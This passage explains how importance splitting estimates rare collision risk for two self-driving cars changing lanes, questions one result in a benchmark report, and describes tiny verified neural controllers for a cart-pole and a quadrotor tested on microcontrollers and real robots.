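A failure limit of 1% is far too high for road traffic. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) simulates two self-driving cars that move from the outer lanes of a three-lane road into the same gap in the middle lane. One car can detect the other within a limited range. If it predicts a collision within ten seconds, it returns to its original lane after an average reaction time of 0.6 seconds. The cars collide without detection, but a longer detection range makes a collision so unlikely that ordinary simulation may never produce one.

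Importance splitting estimates such a probability in stages. Zaker and colleagues drew six nested ellipses around each car. The cars reach the first level when their largest ellipses touch, and they count as having collided when the smallest ones do. The method then works as follows:

1. Start 100 simulations and run each until it reaches the next level or time runs out.
2. Record the share that reached the level.
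3. Discard the others and copy the successful simulations until there are 100 again. If 30 succeeded, this means three copies of each, plus one more of ten chosen at random.
4. Continue from the copies to the next level. After the last level, multiply the six shares.

If one simulation in ten gets through each level, the estimated probability is one in a million, after only 600 partial simulations. Zaker and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times for each detection range and averaged the results.

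| Detection range, relative to the collision ellipse | Importance splitting | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

A collision is about 350 times as likely at the shortest range as at the longest. A test of 459 runs would hardly distinguish the two ranges, because even at the shortest it would finish without a collision 92% of the time. At the longest range, plain simulation would need an average of 1.8 million runs to produce one collision.

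The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* includes the lane change as a benchmark and presents the zeros as evidence that importance splitting is superior. The two methods agree where both found collisions, but the third row is puzzling. Zaker and colleagues don't give the number of plain simulations, though their figure of 7.9000 × 10⁻⁵ would fit 79 collisions in a million runs. A million runs at the next range should have produced seven or eight collisions, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.05%. Either they used fewer runs there, or importance splitting overestimated the risk.

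The table's importance splitting estimates are averages without confidence limits, so none of them is a certificate of the kind SMC-ES produces. Importance splitting also needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. Zaker and colleagues designed theirs by hand, while hpnmg, another tool in the competition report, derives one automatically for its own type of model. The method also requires that copies of a simulation can develop differently. Random disturbances ensure this in the lane change, but all copies of a noise-free Humanoid run would end the same way.

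### Very small policies on real robots

In October 2026, Cao, Curcio and colleagues extended the research on certified controllers to hardware with only kilobytes of memory in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*. Engineers often shrink a large network after training to fit it onto such a device, but this invalidates a statistical certificate because the smaller network is a different policy from the one that passed the test. Cao, Curcio and colleagues instead trained and tested very small networks from the start.

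The networks had two hidden layers of between 2 and 32 neurons each. They controlled either the cart with its pole or a quadrotor, and chose an action 50 or 100 times per second. Some networks worked alone, while others added a correction to a fixed linear controller, which an optimisation program had derived from an approximate model of the robot. With five network sizes and two control rates, each training method had ten attempts per robot:

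| Training method | Cart, verified | Quadrotor, verified |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, network alone | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Evolution strategy, network and linear controller | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning, network alone | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning, network and linear controller | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The policies trained by reinforcement learning had an easier test, which checked only safety and only in the initial region. Among the verified quadrotor policies, larger networks tended to have smaller verified regions, probably because choosing a good search direction with an evolution strategy is harder when there are more parameters. Training took more than ten hours for some quadrotor policies on up to 1,000 processor cores, while the reinforcement-learning runs took about three hours on one core.

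The finished policies need very little memory and computing time. On a 128 MHz microcontroller, they took up 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes and needed 10 to 259 microseconds per decision. At 100 decisions per second, the slowest used 2.6% of the available time. The computing time for a given network varied by less than 25 nanoseconds because the program performs the same operations for every input.

Cao and colleagues then tried the best verified policy of each type on real robots. The network trained alone by the evolution strategy stabilised the cart and flew the quadrotor through a series of waypoints. The policy that included a linear controller made the cart oscillate and crashed the quadrotor at both control rates, although it had passed the statistical test.

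They attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which performs badly when the real quadrotor differs from the approximate model. In a more detailed simulator with the manufacturer's own model, the combined policy flew better than the network alone. Training and testing had included random noise of 5% in the sensors and 1% in the motors, but this noise averages to zero, so it doesn't represent a model that is wrong in the same direction at every step.

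Curcio, Cao and Caccamo had proposed judging a policy's quality before deployment by the size of the verified region. For the quadrotor, that measure would have favoured the wrong design. At 50 decisions per second, the combined policies averaged 94% of the largest possible enlargement, compared with 82% for the networks alone.
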